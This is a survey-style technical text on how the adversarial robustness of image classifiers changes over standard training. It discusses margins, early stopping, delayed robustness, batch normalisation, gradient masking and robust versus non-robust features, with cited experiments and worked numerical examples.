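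Cross-entropy can rise while error falls because it also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test images right with a loss of 0.1 each and 10 wrong with a loss of 2 each. The average loss is 0.29. Later it gets 92 right with a loss of 0.01 each and 8 wrong with a loss of 8 each, because it is much more confident in its remaining mistakes. The average loss rises to 0.65.

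Larger logits could therefore explain part of the rise in loss under attack and in the input gradient, but not the rise in vulnerability, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. Gradient masking cannot explain the rise in vulnerability either, because it would have made the later networks look more robust.

#### Stopping early

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the 20 epochs with the lowest test cross-entropy to the last 20 epochs of training. The later networks could have higher clean accuracy, but they were much more vulnerable. The last few points of accuracy came with considerably larger input gradients. The comparison, in the appendix, uses the minimum of the test loss, and their curves show the training loss falling steadily. In their introduction, however, they describe these changes as the effect of training after the training loss has reached its minimum.

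The choice of stopping rule therefore affects robustness even if nobody runs an attack. The checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy tends to come late in training. The checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy comes earlier, and in these experiments it was less accurate but also less vulnerable.

The benefit applies to very small perturbations. Enlarging the images also made the networks more sensitive. After training, the sum of the absolute input gradients grew with the square root of the number of input values. An image with 256 pixels per side has 64 times as many values as one with 32, so the sum is eight times larger if it is proportional to that square root. To a first approximation, a perturbation of 0.2/255 on the enlarged images then raises the loss as much as one of 1.6/255 does at the original size. That is still well below 8/255, and early stopping of standard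 training is no substitute for adversarial training against perturbations that large.

#### Training images and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, after about 50 epochs, the average input gradient kept shrinking on training images but kept growing on test images. They compared images with 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. The differences between sizes disappeared on the training set, even without adversarial training, but larger images continued to have larger gradients on the test set. The increase in loss caused by the attack followed the same pattern, becoming steadily smaller on training images.

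This can be compatible with the Fashion-MNIST results, where training and test margins were about the same, although the two appear to conflict. The loss gradient depends on confidence, while the margin does not. In the two-class case, the gradient is the slope of the logit gap multiplied by $1 - p_y$, the probability of the wrong class. That probability is about 0.00005 for a training image with a logit gap of 10, and 0.88 for a misclassified test image with a gap of −2. If the logits are equally steep around both images, the test image's gradient is about 19,000 times larger.

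Small gradients on training images are weak evidence of robustness, because a network can produce them simply by becoming confident. Tracking robustness during training requires measuring it on held-out images.

### Can overfitting improve robustness?

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. In 2020, Déniz and colleagues claimed that overfitting can nonetheless improve robustness. They had compared only the first and last epochs and had no control run without overfitting. In *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno (2021) tried to fill both gaps by testing the networks at every epoch.

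The experiments used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has 5,000 training and 8,000 test photographs of 96 × 96 pixels. In the normal runs, validation accuracy rose over all 35 epochs. Other runs used a learning rate of 0.0024, chosen to make the networks overfit. In these runs, validation accuracy peaked between about epochs 5 and 10 and then declined, while training accuracy climbed to 90% or more. Each run was repeated on five different splits of the training data.

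Pedraza and colleagues' most informative attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for a very small successful perturbation. Its success rate rose along with test accuracy in the normal runs and settled at around 50–60% in the overfitting runs. FGSM and PGD fooled the networks throughout both kinds of run, but this was to be expected because the study allowed them to change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the range, as is common on MNIST.

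The difference in the Carlini and Wagner results probably comes from reusing attacked images across checkpoints. For each run, Pedraza and colleagues built one set of attacked images against the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, then tested the other checkpoints on the same images. In a normal run, this checkpoint was usually the last one. The earlier networks differed from it, so the attack worked less well on them, and its success rose as training approached epoch 35. In an overfitting run, the attacked checkpoint came near the beginning. The later networks had changed since then, which by itself makes old attacks less effective.

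The Carlini and Wagner images were especially sensitive to such changes because they lay very close to the decision boundary of the network they were built to fool, so a slight shift of the boundary could put them back on the correct side. In the normal runs on CIFAR-10, their average ℓ2 distance from the original images was 0.43, compared with 8.10 for PGD.

Pedraza and colleagues also calculated three scores directly for each checkpoint, which avoids this problem, but the scores disagree:

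| Score | Normal training | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, on STL-10 (higher suggests more robust) | 0.4 to 1.0 | rises from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Smallest FGSM perturbation that succeeds | almost constant, slightly falling | almost constant, slightly rising |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input (higher suggests less robust) | peaks at about 1.4 | 2.0 to 9.0 |

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label. For each rival class, it divides the predicted class's lead by the steepest slope of that lead among sampled points nearby. It gives the strongest support for the claim, but only on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, the values were similar in both kinds of run and varied more under overfitting. If the calculation uses probabilities, a very confident network can also score highly because its outputs barely change near the image. The sensitivity score points the other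 way, since larger input gradients went with greater vulnerability in the networks studied by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

Pedraza and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the claim. They reason that because an adversarial example can lie arbitrarily close to a training image, a network that fits its training images very closely should also do well on images right next to them. The shrinking gradients on training images are consistent with this, but the gradients on test images grew at the same time, and robust accuracy is normally measured on test images. Fitting the training set can also do harm when some of its labels are wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions under which a classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly becomes vulnerable to adversarial examples.

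The answer also depends on whether overfitting is measured by test error or test loss. In the experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, test error never began to rise, but test loss did, and vulnerability rose with it. On Fashion-MNIST, margins shrank even while test error was falling, so a network can lose margin without overfitting in the usual sense. The claim that overfitting improves robustness remains unproven for convolutional networks, and the best-controlled measurements of test loss are evidence against it.

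### Recent measurements and stronger attacks

AutoAttack results for standard training usually describe finished networks, but Mirsadeghi (2026), in *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off*, reports two checkpoints. Standard training was a baseline in a study of adversarial training with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each run lasted 100 epochs, and all attacks had a limit of 8/255. The summary figures for robust accuracy are:

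| Attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.22% | 5.42% |
| PGD, ten steps | 1.64% | 0.70% |
| AutoAttack | 0.98% | 0.45% |

Under every attack, robust accuracy was lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the best checkpoint can never be worse than the last, and two points do not show what happened between them. The level of robust accuracy is more informative than the change. Even the best checkpoint kept less than 1% under AutoAttack, so a full curve at 8/255 would be almost flat. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was more than eight times as high under FGSM, so most of the images counted as robust in an FGSM curve could still be misclassified under a stronger attack.

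*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) provides more detailed curves, but for graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. It measures clean and attacked accuracy at every epoch on Cora and CiteSeer, two datasets of scientific papers linked by citations. Clean accuracy rose until it levelled off, while the gap between clean and attacked accuracy widened with further training. The paper recommends stopping where attacked accuracy is highest and clean accuracy is already near its final value. The pattern resembles the result on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but it cannot confirm the curve for image classifiers because changing a graph is a different kind of attack from changing pixels.

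### Which features recur

The most consistent finding for convolutional networks is that the average margin falls early in training. This happened on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in networks of different sizes. Another recurring result is that clean accuracy can improve while robustness gets worse, whether robustness is measured by the margin or by the share of labels that an attack changes.

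The start and end of the curve vary more between experiments. The average margin jumped after the first epoch in one experiment and fell from the start in the other. Late in training, it kept falling on Fashion-MNIST but levelled off in the ResNet-50. Vulnerability rose late in training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but the gradients depend on image size, which suggests that the rise would be smaller at the usual resolution.

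Some of the disagreement comes from the measure. The following example uses invented figures for one network and 100 test images.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled images | 60 | 85 | 92 |
| Margins of these images | all 4/255 | all 2/255 | half 1.5/255, half 0.5/255 |
| Average of these margins | 4/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2/255 | 60% | 85% | 92% |
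| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 60% | 85% | 46% |
| Robust accuracy at 3/255 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The average margin falls throughout training, as it did on Fashion-MNIST after the first epoch. Robust accuracy rises steadily at the smallest ε. At the middle ε, it rises and then falls, as it did for enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where the networks were sensitive enough for an attack of 0.2/255 to reveal the decline. At the largest ε, it drops to zero early and stays near zero for most of training, which is consistent with the AutoAttack figures at 8/255 for ordinary networks.

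## Can robustness appear long after accuracy has levelled off?

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report that ordinary training can make a network robust if it goes on long enough. They trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and attacked the test images with PGD throughout training. The network began to resist the attack after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps its robust accuracy almost matched its clean accuracy. They called this "delayed robustness", by analogy with "grokking", in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data.

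The length of this delay in epochs depends on the batch size. With 64 images per batch, the smaller of the two sizes that Humayun and colleagues compared, 10,000 steps are about 13 epochs and 200,000 steps are about 256. Many experiments on standard training stop well before that, so their declining robustness curves do not rule out a later recovery.

In the 2024 experiments, robustness also rose late in networks with five convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. None of these networks used weight decay or batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets. All were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the update size separately for each weight. The results are plotted as curves, with no list of final percentages.

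### Local complexity

Humayun and colleagues explain the late rise by a change in the function that the network computes. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero, and the images for which the sum is exactly zero form that unit's boundary. Between these boundaries, the whole network is linear:

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega$$

Here ω is one linear region, a patch of the space of possible images where the same matrix $A_\omega$ and offset $b_\omega$ apply. A large network has an enormous number of these regions. Their boundaries are different from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

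Local complexity is an estimate of how many unit boundaries pass close to an image. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another, and move the image a distance r both ways along each. This gives 50 points around the image.
2. Pass the points through the first layer. If a unit's sum is positive at some points and negative at others, its boundary cuts through the neighbourhood, and the unit adds 1 to the count.
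3. Pass the resulting values to the next layer and count again, and so on through the network.
4. Add up the counts from all layers and average the total over many images, usually 1,024.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.4, and a unit computes $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.118$. Its sum at the image is 0.018. With r = 0.005, moving the first pixel gives 0.033 and 0.003, and moving the second gives 0.038 and −0.002. One of the four sums is negative, so the unit adds 1 to the count. If training raised the constant to 0.15, the sum at the image would be 0.05, all four sums would be positive, and the unit would add nothing.

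In most of the experiments, local complexity fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training images, and then fell again. The second fall always began before robust accuracy rose. Humayun and colleagues call this second fall region migration, because the unit boundaries move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary. They do not know why it happens so late.

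The direct evidence that regions gather near the decision boundary comes from dense networks trained on MNIST, where the regions were computed exactly in flat slices of the input space. In one network, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of equal area further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. For the convolutional networks, regions were counted around images and around random points, and those counts cannot show where the boundaries between regions moved.

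A network with few unit boundaries around an image is nearly linear there, but a linear function can still be fragile. A linear classifier has no unit boundaries, yet Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that tiny changes to thousands of pixels can shift its output by a large amount. The margin depends on how steeply the logits change as well as on whether they change linearly.

Local complexity is also measured over a far smaller neighbourhood than an attack can reach. If both use the same pixel scale, the points used to measure it around a CIFAR-10 image lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.005, whereas an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.03 can move the image by up to 1.66, more than 300 times as far. Larger neighbourhoods are harder to measure because the network's layers distort them. In a CIFAR-10 network, the distortion stayed low only up to a radius of about 0.014.

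### When the effect appears

Humayun and colleagues varied the network, the data and the training settings to see what brings delayed robustness forward or holds it back.

| Change | Network and dataset | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | absent or much later |
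| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | dense network, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | dense network, MNIST | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | dense network, MNIST | earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | dense network, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | dense network, MNIST | later |

The batch-size result should be read with care because the curves are plotted against training steps. A step with 512 images covers eight times as much data as a step with 64, so an effect that appears after fewer steps may appear after more epochs. The paper is also inconsistent about weight decay. The summary table lists a delay on MNIST, but in the main text weight decay could either delay or hasten region migration in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

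### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises each unit's summed input using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses stored averages of these statistics instead. Most ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, so whether the finding of delayed robustness applies to the networks people usually train depends on how these layers affect it.

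The proposed explanation is that batch normalisation keeps unit boundaries close to the data. Before the learned shift, subtracting the mean places a unit's boundary through the middle of the batch, the offset that minimises the average squared distance between the boundary and the images, measured in the layer's input space. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with batch normalisation, local complexity still fell late in training but stayed higher than without it, and robust accuracy did not rise. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept increasing.

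Earlier work had linked batch normalisation to vulnerability in finished networks. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained several VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without shortcuts, and a WideResNet on clean images. They trained the networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD.

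| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% → 93.0% | 40.3% → 28.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |

The WideResNet described as having no batch normalisation still had one such layer, and used a special weight initialisation in place of the others. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.03, measured on images rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. After rescaling, CIFAR-10 pixels ranged from −2 to 2, so the limit was only 0.75% of the range, or about 1.9/255. These networks kept so much of their accuracy because the limit was this small, even though they were not trained on adversarial images.

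Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the difference. Galloway and colleagues also took adversarial images made for one ImageNet network and tested them on others, a method that does not rely on the target's own gradients. The networks with batch normalisation again did worse.

Galloway's team also qualify the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that larger images make networks more vulnerable. They regard batch normalisation as a confounding factor in that work. They tested dense networks on enlarged MNIST images at ε = 0.1, with weight decay and without batch normalisation. Robust accuracy was 87.9% for images 56 and 84 pixels wide. Without weight decay, it was 53.2% at 56 pixels and 47.6% at 84. Vulnerability therefore need not grow with image size, although these networks were not convolutional.

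Researchers do not agree on why batch normalisation harms robustness. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports the same effect for other forms of normalisation, and attributes it to greater reliance on features that help predict the label but change easily under attack. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the harm to the estimated averages, which attacked images can shift, and proposes a different normalisation layer. Neither explanation requires a late rise in robustness. Galloway's figures are not evidence of one either, because they describe finished networks and the gap could have existed from early in training.

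### The size and strength of the attack

Humayun and colleagues ran PGD on the colour images with six per-pixel limits between 0.03 and 0.20. Each attack took ten steps of 0.0156. Without a random start, no pixel could move by more than 0.156, so the limits of 0.16 and 0.20 would have had no effect and the two attacks would have been identical. A random start would help only partly, because with a limit of 0.20, about 39% of pixel values would begin close enough to a given edge of the allowed range to reach it in ten steps.

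It is unclear from the text whether the attack used a random start. Either way, the attack's short reach affects only the largest limits. Because it affects every checkpoint equally, it would make the network look more robust than it is throughout training but would not by itself make the curve rise.

The text also omits the scale of the pixel values, which matters more. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the limits ranged from 7.7/255 to 51/255. On the scale Galloway's team used for CIFAR-10, they ranged from 1.9/255 to 12.8/255. The smallest attack could therefore have been close to the usual benchmark limit or only a quarter of it.

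If the limit was close to 8/255, the result would be highly unusual. Even the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, which was trained for robustness, had a gap of 18 points between clean and robust accuracy. Humayun's ResNet-18 would have nearly closed the gap by training on clean images alone. The attack used on it was weaker than AutoAttack, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but a claim this large needs a stronger test.

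Galloway and colleagues provide a rough comparison at a small perturbation limit. They trained a VGG8 without batch normalisation for up to 350 epochs, which is about 137,000 steps if the batches had 128 images, as in their SVHN experiments. Robust accuracy at about 1.9/255 was 55.6%, compared with 52.9% in a shorter run of 150 epochs, and was still about 34 points below the longer run's clean accuracy of 89.3%. However, they used stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and they also cut the learning rate twice in the longer run.

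### Could gradient masking produce the curve?

The ResNet-18 experiment had the conditions in which gradient masking tends to develop. The network trained without weight decay for a long time after fitting its data, so its logits could have grown until the gradient was too small for PGD to make progress. Measured robust accuracy would then have risen towards clean accuracy, which is almost exactly where the reported curve ended.

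The conditions in the table do not distinguish masking from real robustness. Weight decay limits the size of the logits, so it could delay masking as easily as region migration. Random labels take longer to fit, which would also delay the growth of confidence. Wider networks may fit their training images sooner and become confident earlier.

Comparing accuracy across values of ε is a better test for masking. A stalled attack does not lower accuracy at any ε, so masking would move all six curves towards clean accuracy. If the network had become robust to small changes only, accuracy at ε = 0.20 would stay well below accuracy at ε = 0.03. A random start makes this comparison less reliable, because the initial noise can cause a few errors even when the gradient is zero.

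Some evidence counts against masking. The fall in local complexity cannot be an artefact of a failed attack, because measuring it requires neither gradients nor labels. Humayun and colleagues also report that robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose late in training, but they do not say which network or value of ε they used in that test.

The late rise in robustness of the dense networks on MNIST is harder to explain by masking if, as a later replication describes, they were trained with squared error. This loss pushes the correct output towards 1 and the others towards 0, so even a perfect fit puts the correct output only 1 ahead, far too small a lead for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. A real late rise on MNIST is therefore plausible, but it does not establish what happened in the CIFAR-10 networks.

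### Very large activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), a separate group, published that replication in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They found that region migration coincides with the growth of a few values inside the network, called massive activations, that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the largest reached about 15,000.

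They argue that such a value pushes an image's internal representation away from the unit boundaries. The distance from a representation $h$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$ is:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\|w\|}$$

For a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no offset, the representation (1, −0.7) is 0.04 from the boundary. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.4. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for dense networks with shortcuts. Their theorem requires the large value to dominate the representation at every layer, and every unit to give it enough weight. It does not cover normalisation layers.

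The argument explains why local complexity might fall, but not whether the predicted label becomes more stable. A representation can be deep inside a linear region and still be close to the decision boundary. Large activations could also cause gradient masking. In the ResNet-18, activations grew from layer to layer. If a value of 15,000 reached the last layer intact, a difference of 0.01 between two classes' weights would separate their logits by 150, enough for every cross-entropy gradient to round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. ResNets average over positions in the image before the last layer, which would reduce the effect by an unknown amount. Region migration and masking could therefore have the same cause and appear at the same time.

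Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking, and the robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 still rose late in training. They trained the network with Adam, cross-entropy loss and batches of 256, without batch normalisation or weight decay. Their AutoAttack was lighter than the standard version, with ten steps and five restarts for each gradient-based attack and 2,000 queries for Square Attack. However, it included attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits, and Square Attack needs no gradients, so vanishing cross-entropy gradients alone cannot explain the rise.

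The replication's perturbation limit, however, was only ε = 0.0025, one twelfth of the smallest value in the 2024 experiments. The appendices do not state the input scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.64/255, less than one level of an 8-bit image. It would be smaller still if the inputs had unit variance. The replication therefore supports a late gain in robustness to very small perturbations, but it did not test the claim for perturbations of 0.03 and above.

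The same limit applied to two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and are not convolutional. They showed the late rise even with layer normalisation, which rescales each representation separately, without using the rest of the batch, so normalisation itself does not seem to prevent the rise.

The test of whether large activations cause the change included only one image model, a smaller transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Setting its four largest activations to zero raised local complexity from 47.55 to 61.97 and lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. But zeroing the largest ones also reduced clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so some of the lost stability may reflect general damage to the network. There was no equivalent test on the ResNet-18.

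### A long run in which robustness declined

Long training without batch normalisation does not always produce delayed robustness. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six convolutional layers on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps with batches of 256, or about 9,000 passes through the data. In the run with ordinary weight decay, robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at 4/255, declined as training progressed.

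A second run replaced weight decay with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. Robust accuracy then improved during training. The penalty directly discourages steep changes in the outputs around the training images, which standard training does not limit. This fits the objection that having fewer unit boundaries near an image is not enough for robustness if the function between them remains steep.

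The decline does not directly contradict the ResNet-18 result, because the training setups differed. Walker and colleagues used squared error, removed the offset from every unit, and trained on a small part of the dataset. They also applied weight decay, which may delay region migration, and stopped far short of 200,000 steps. But they trained well past the 10,000 steps at which the ResNet-18 had begun to resist PGD, and they used a stronger attack with a clearly stated limit. The "always" in the 2024 paper's title is therefore too strong for robustness in convolutional networks.

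## Why would ordinary training reduce robustness?

Standard training doesn't limit how fast the loss rises as an image changes slightly. This explains why a finished network can be fragile, but not why it should become more fragile as training continues. Researchers have proposed four causes: input gradients grow, the network tends to learn robust features before fragile ones, it fits the training data exactly, and its weights move away from their starting values.

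### Growing input gradients

Let $g$ be the input gradient at an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost along a straight slope:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size ε and the sign of $g_i$, as in FGSM. Each term is then $\varepsilon |g_i|$, so the largest rise in loss is:

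$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For an ℓ2 attack, the best direction is along the gradient itself, and the rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the gradient's average absolute value is 0.001, its ℓ1 norm is 3.07, and an attack at 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.096. An average of 0.01 gives a norm of 30.7 and a rise of about 0.96. If the network initially gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the smaller rise lowers it to 0.86 and leaves the label unchanged, while the larger rise lowers it to 0.36, which is an error if there are only two classes. Even with the larger gradient, random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 would typically change the loss by only about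 0.017 if all the gradient's entries have the same size.

The straight-line estimate tends to be too low for confident networks. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit gap, and this curve gets steeper as the gap shrinks. If an attack lowers the gap from 3 to −1, the straight-line estimate, using the slope at 3, is a rise of 0.19, but the loss rises by 1.26.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether input gradients cause vulnerability by training networks with a penalty on gradient size. The networks had six convolutional layers and were trained on CIFAR-10. They trained other networks of the same design on attacked images instead. Under an attack of 0.5% of the pixel range, both methods gave nearly the same vulnerability at any given clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the penalty acts only on the gradient. The experiment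 covers small attacks on small networks, and a larger perturbation can move an image far outside the region where the gradient is constant.

Input gradients can be large before training begins. The same paper proves that in a network with random starting weights, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values, $d$. The usual starting weights have a variance of about one divided by the number of inputs to a unit, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. Each input value's gradient then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, but there are $d$ of them, so the sum of their absolute values grows like $\sqrt{d}$. The proof covers ordinary convolutional and dense layers but not ResNet shortcuts.

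Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that training makes the loss flat around the training images but leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere close to what it was at the start. They note that gradients on test images grow late in training and depend on image size in the same way as they did before training. This is plausible, but a change in the scale of the logits can also produce some of that growth.

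### Larger logits or a closer boundary?

Multiplying all the logits by a constant $c$ leaves every label and every margin unchanged. With two classes, however, it changes the size of the loss gradient to

$$\frac{c}{1 + e^{cm}} \times \text{the slope of } m$$

where $m$ is the logit gap before scaling. As $c$ grows, the gradient eventually vanishes on correctly labelled images and grows roughly in proportion to $c$ on misclassified ones. The following example has gaps of 1 and −1, and a test set of 92 correct and 8 misclassified images. All gradients are in units of the slope of $m$.

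| Scale $c$ | Correct image | Misclassified image | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 4.97 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 0.80 |

The average test gradient more than doubles even though the decision boundary has not moved. On a training set with no errors, the gradient would fall almost to zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed the same divergence between training and test gradients. Because it can occur without the boundary moving, it is not by itself evidence that images have become easier to attack.

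Dividing the logit gap by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient can reveal a real change, because any common scale cancels. For a linear classifier, the result is exactly the ℓ∞ margin. The measured curves on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and on Fashion-MNIST show that the boundary did move closer to at least some images, so scale is not the whole explanation. Gradients describe how the boundary moves closer but don't explain the timing.

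### Robust and non-robust features

One possible reason is that a network learns different kinds of evidence at different times. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and write the two possible labels as $y = -1$ and $y = 1$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

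$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attack can make it misleading. For example, suppose feature A has an average agreement of 0.8 with the correct label, and an attack can lower it by 0.3. Feature B has an agreement of 0.9, but the attack can lower it by 1.5. A classifier that uses only A scores 0.8 on clean images and 0.5 under attack. If it adds B with equal weight, its clean score rises to 1.7, but its score under attack can fall to −0.1. Standard training favors adding B because it optimizes only for performance on clean images.

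Ilyas and colleagues showed that real images contain features of this kind. They made a small adversarial change to each CIFAR-10 image to push a standard network towards another class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged, so the new labels appeared wrong. When the new labels were chosen at random, new networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for networks trained on the original data.

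In a second version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy. The visible content could only have lowered this figure, so they must have learned something useful from the small perturbations.

The reverse experiment removed non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until its activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. Standard training on these adjusted images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. When they used a standard network to make the adjustments instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore determine robustness even when the training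 method stays the same.

Other work questions how widely this account applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if they are as useful as natural features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make the two kinds hard to learn separately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for such attacks.

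#### Do robust features come first?

Benz, Zhang and Kweon claim in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. Their clearest evidence comes from an artificial dataset based on CIFAR-10, in which each image's robust features indicated one class and its non-robust features indicated another. They trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on this dataset and scored its predictions separately against the two classes.

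Agreement with the robust features peaked at around 80% within a few epochs, then dropped sharply. Agreement with the non-robust features grew slowly and eventually exceeded agreement with the robust features. Without batch normalisation, the network used only the robust features throughout.

In this dataset, robust and non-robust features indicate different classes, so the network can rely more on one kind only by relying less on the other. In ordinary images, both kinds indicate the same class, and a network can add non-robust features without dropping robust ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which kind this network learned faster, but weak evidence that ordinary training erases what a network learned first.

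Benz and colleagues also measured how similar the input gradient at an image is to the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of it. The similarity fell during standard training on CIFAR-10, which they interpret as a shift towards non-robust features. However, the measure reflects the curvature of the loss, which is only one part of vulnerability. A linear two-class classifier, for example, has parallel gradients everywhere, so its similarity is the highest possible even if a tiny perturbation can fool it.

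Their own results also limit what the artificial dataset can explain. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had 92.15% clean accuracy but only 49.33% robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures for the equivalent network were 71.60% and 2.17%. If networks without batch normalisation relied only on robust features, such small attacks should reduce their accuracy much less.

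*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested the proposed order with transferred attacks. An attacker builds adversarial images against one network, the surrogate, and uses them on another, the target. Surrogates saved partway through training produce more successful attacks than fully trained ones. A common explanation was that the earlier networks contain more robust features, which other networks are more likely to share.

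If that were right, a surrogate trained on robust features should get worse with further training, and one trained on non-robust features should get better. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates on two of the altered CIFAR-10 datasets from the 2019 experiments, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. They then used each surrogate, as saved at every epoch, to attack ten ordinary networks. Both surrogates were most effective between about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined.

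They also reversed the test, using an ordinary surrogate to attack four targets, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust features. Attacks from the same surrogate epoch worked best against all four. They chose perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255 to suit each target, so only the timing of the peaks, not the success rates, can be compared across targets.

The timing of the peak in transfer success depended on when the learning rate was cut. In a 150-epoch run with tenfold cuts at epochs 50 and 100, transfer was most successful between epochs 51 and 55. When Gubri and colleagues made a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the cut, although it was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, there was no peak. Each cut also reduced the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change.

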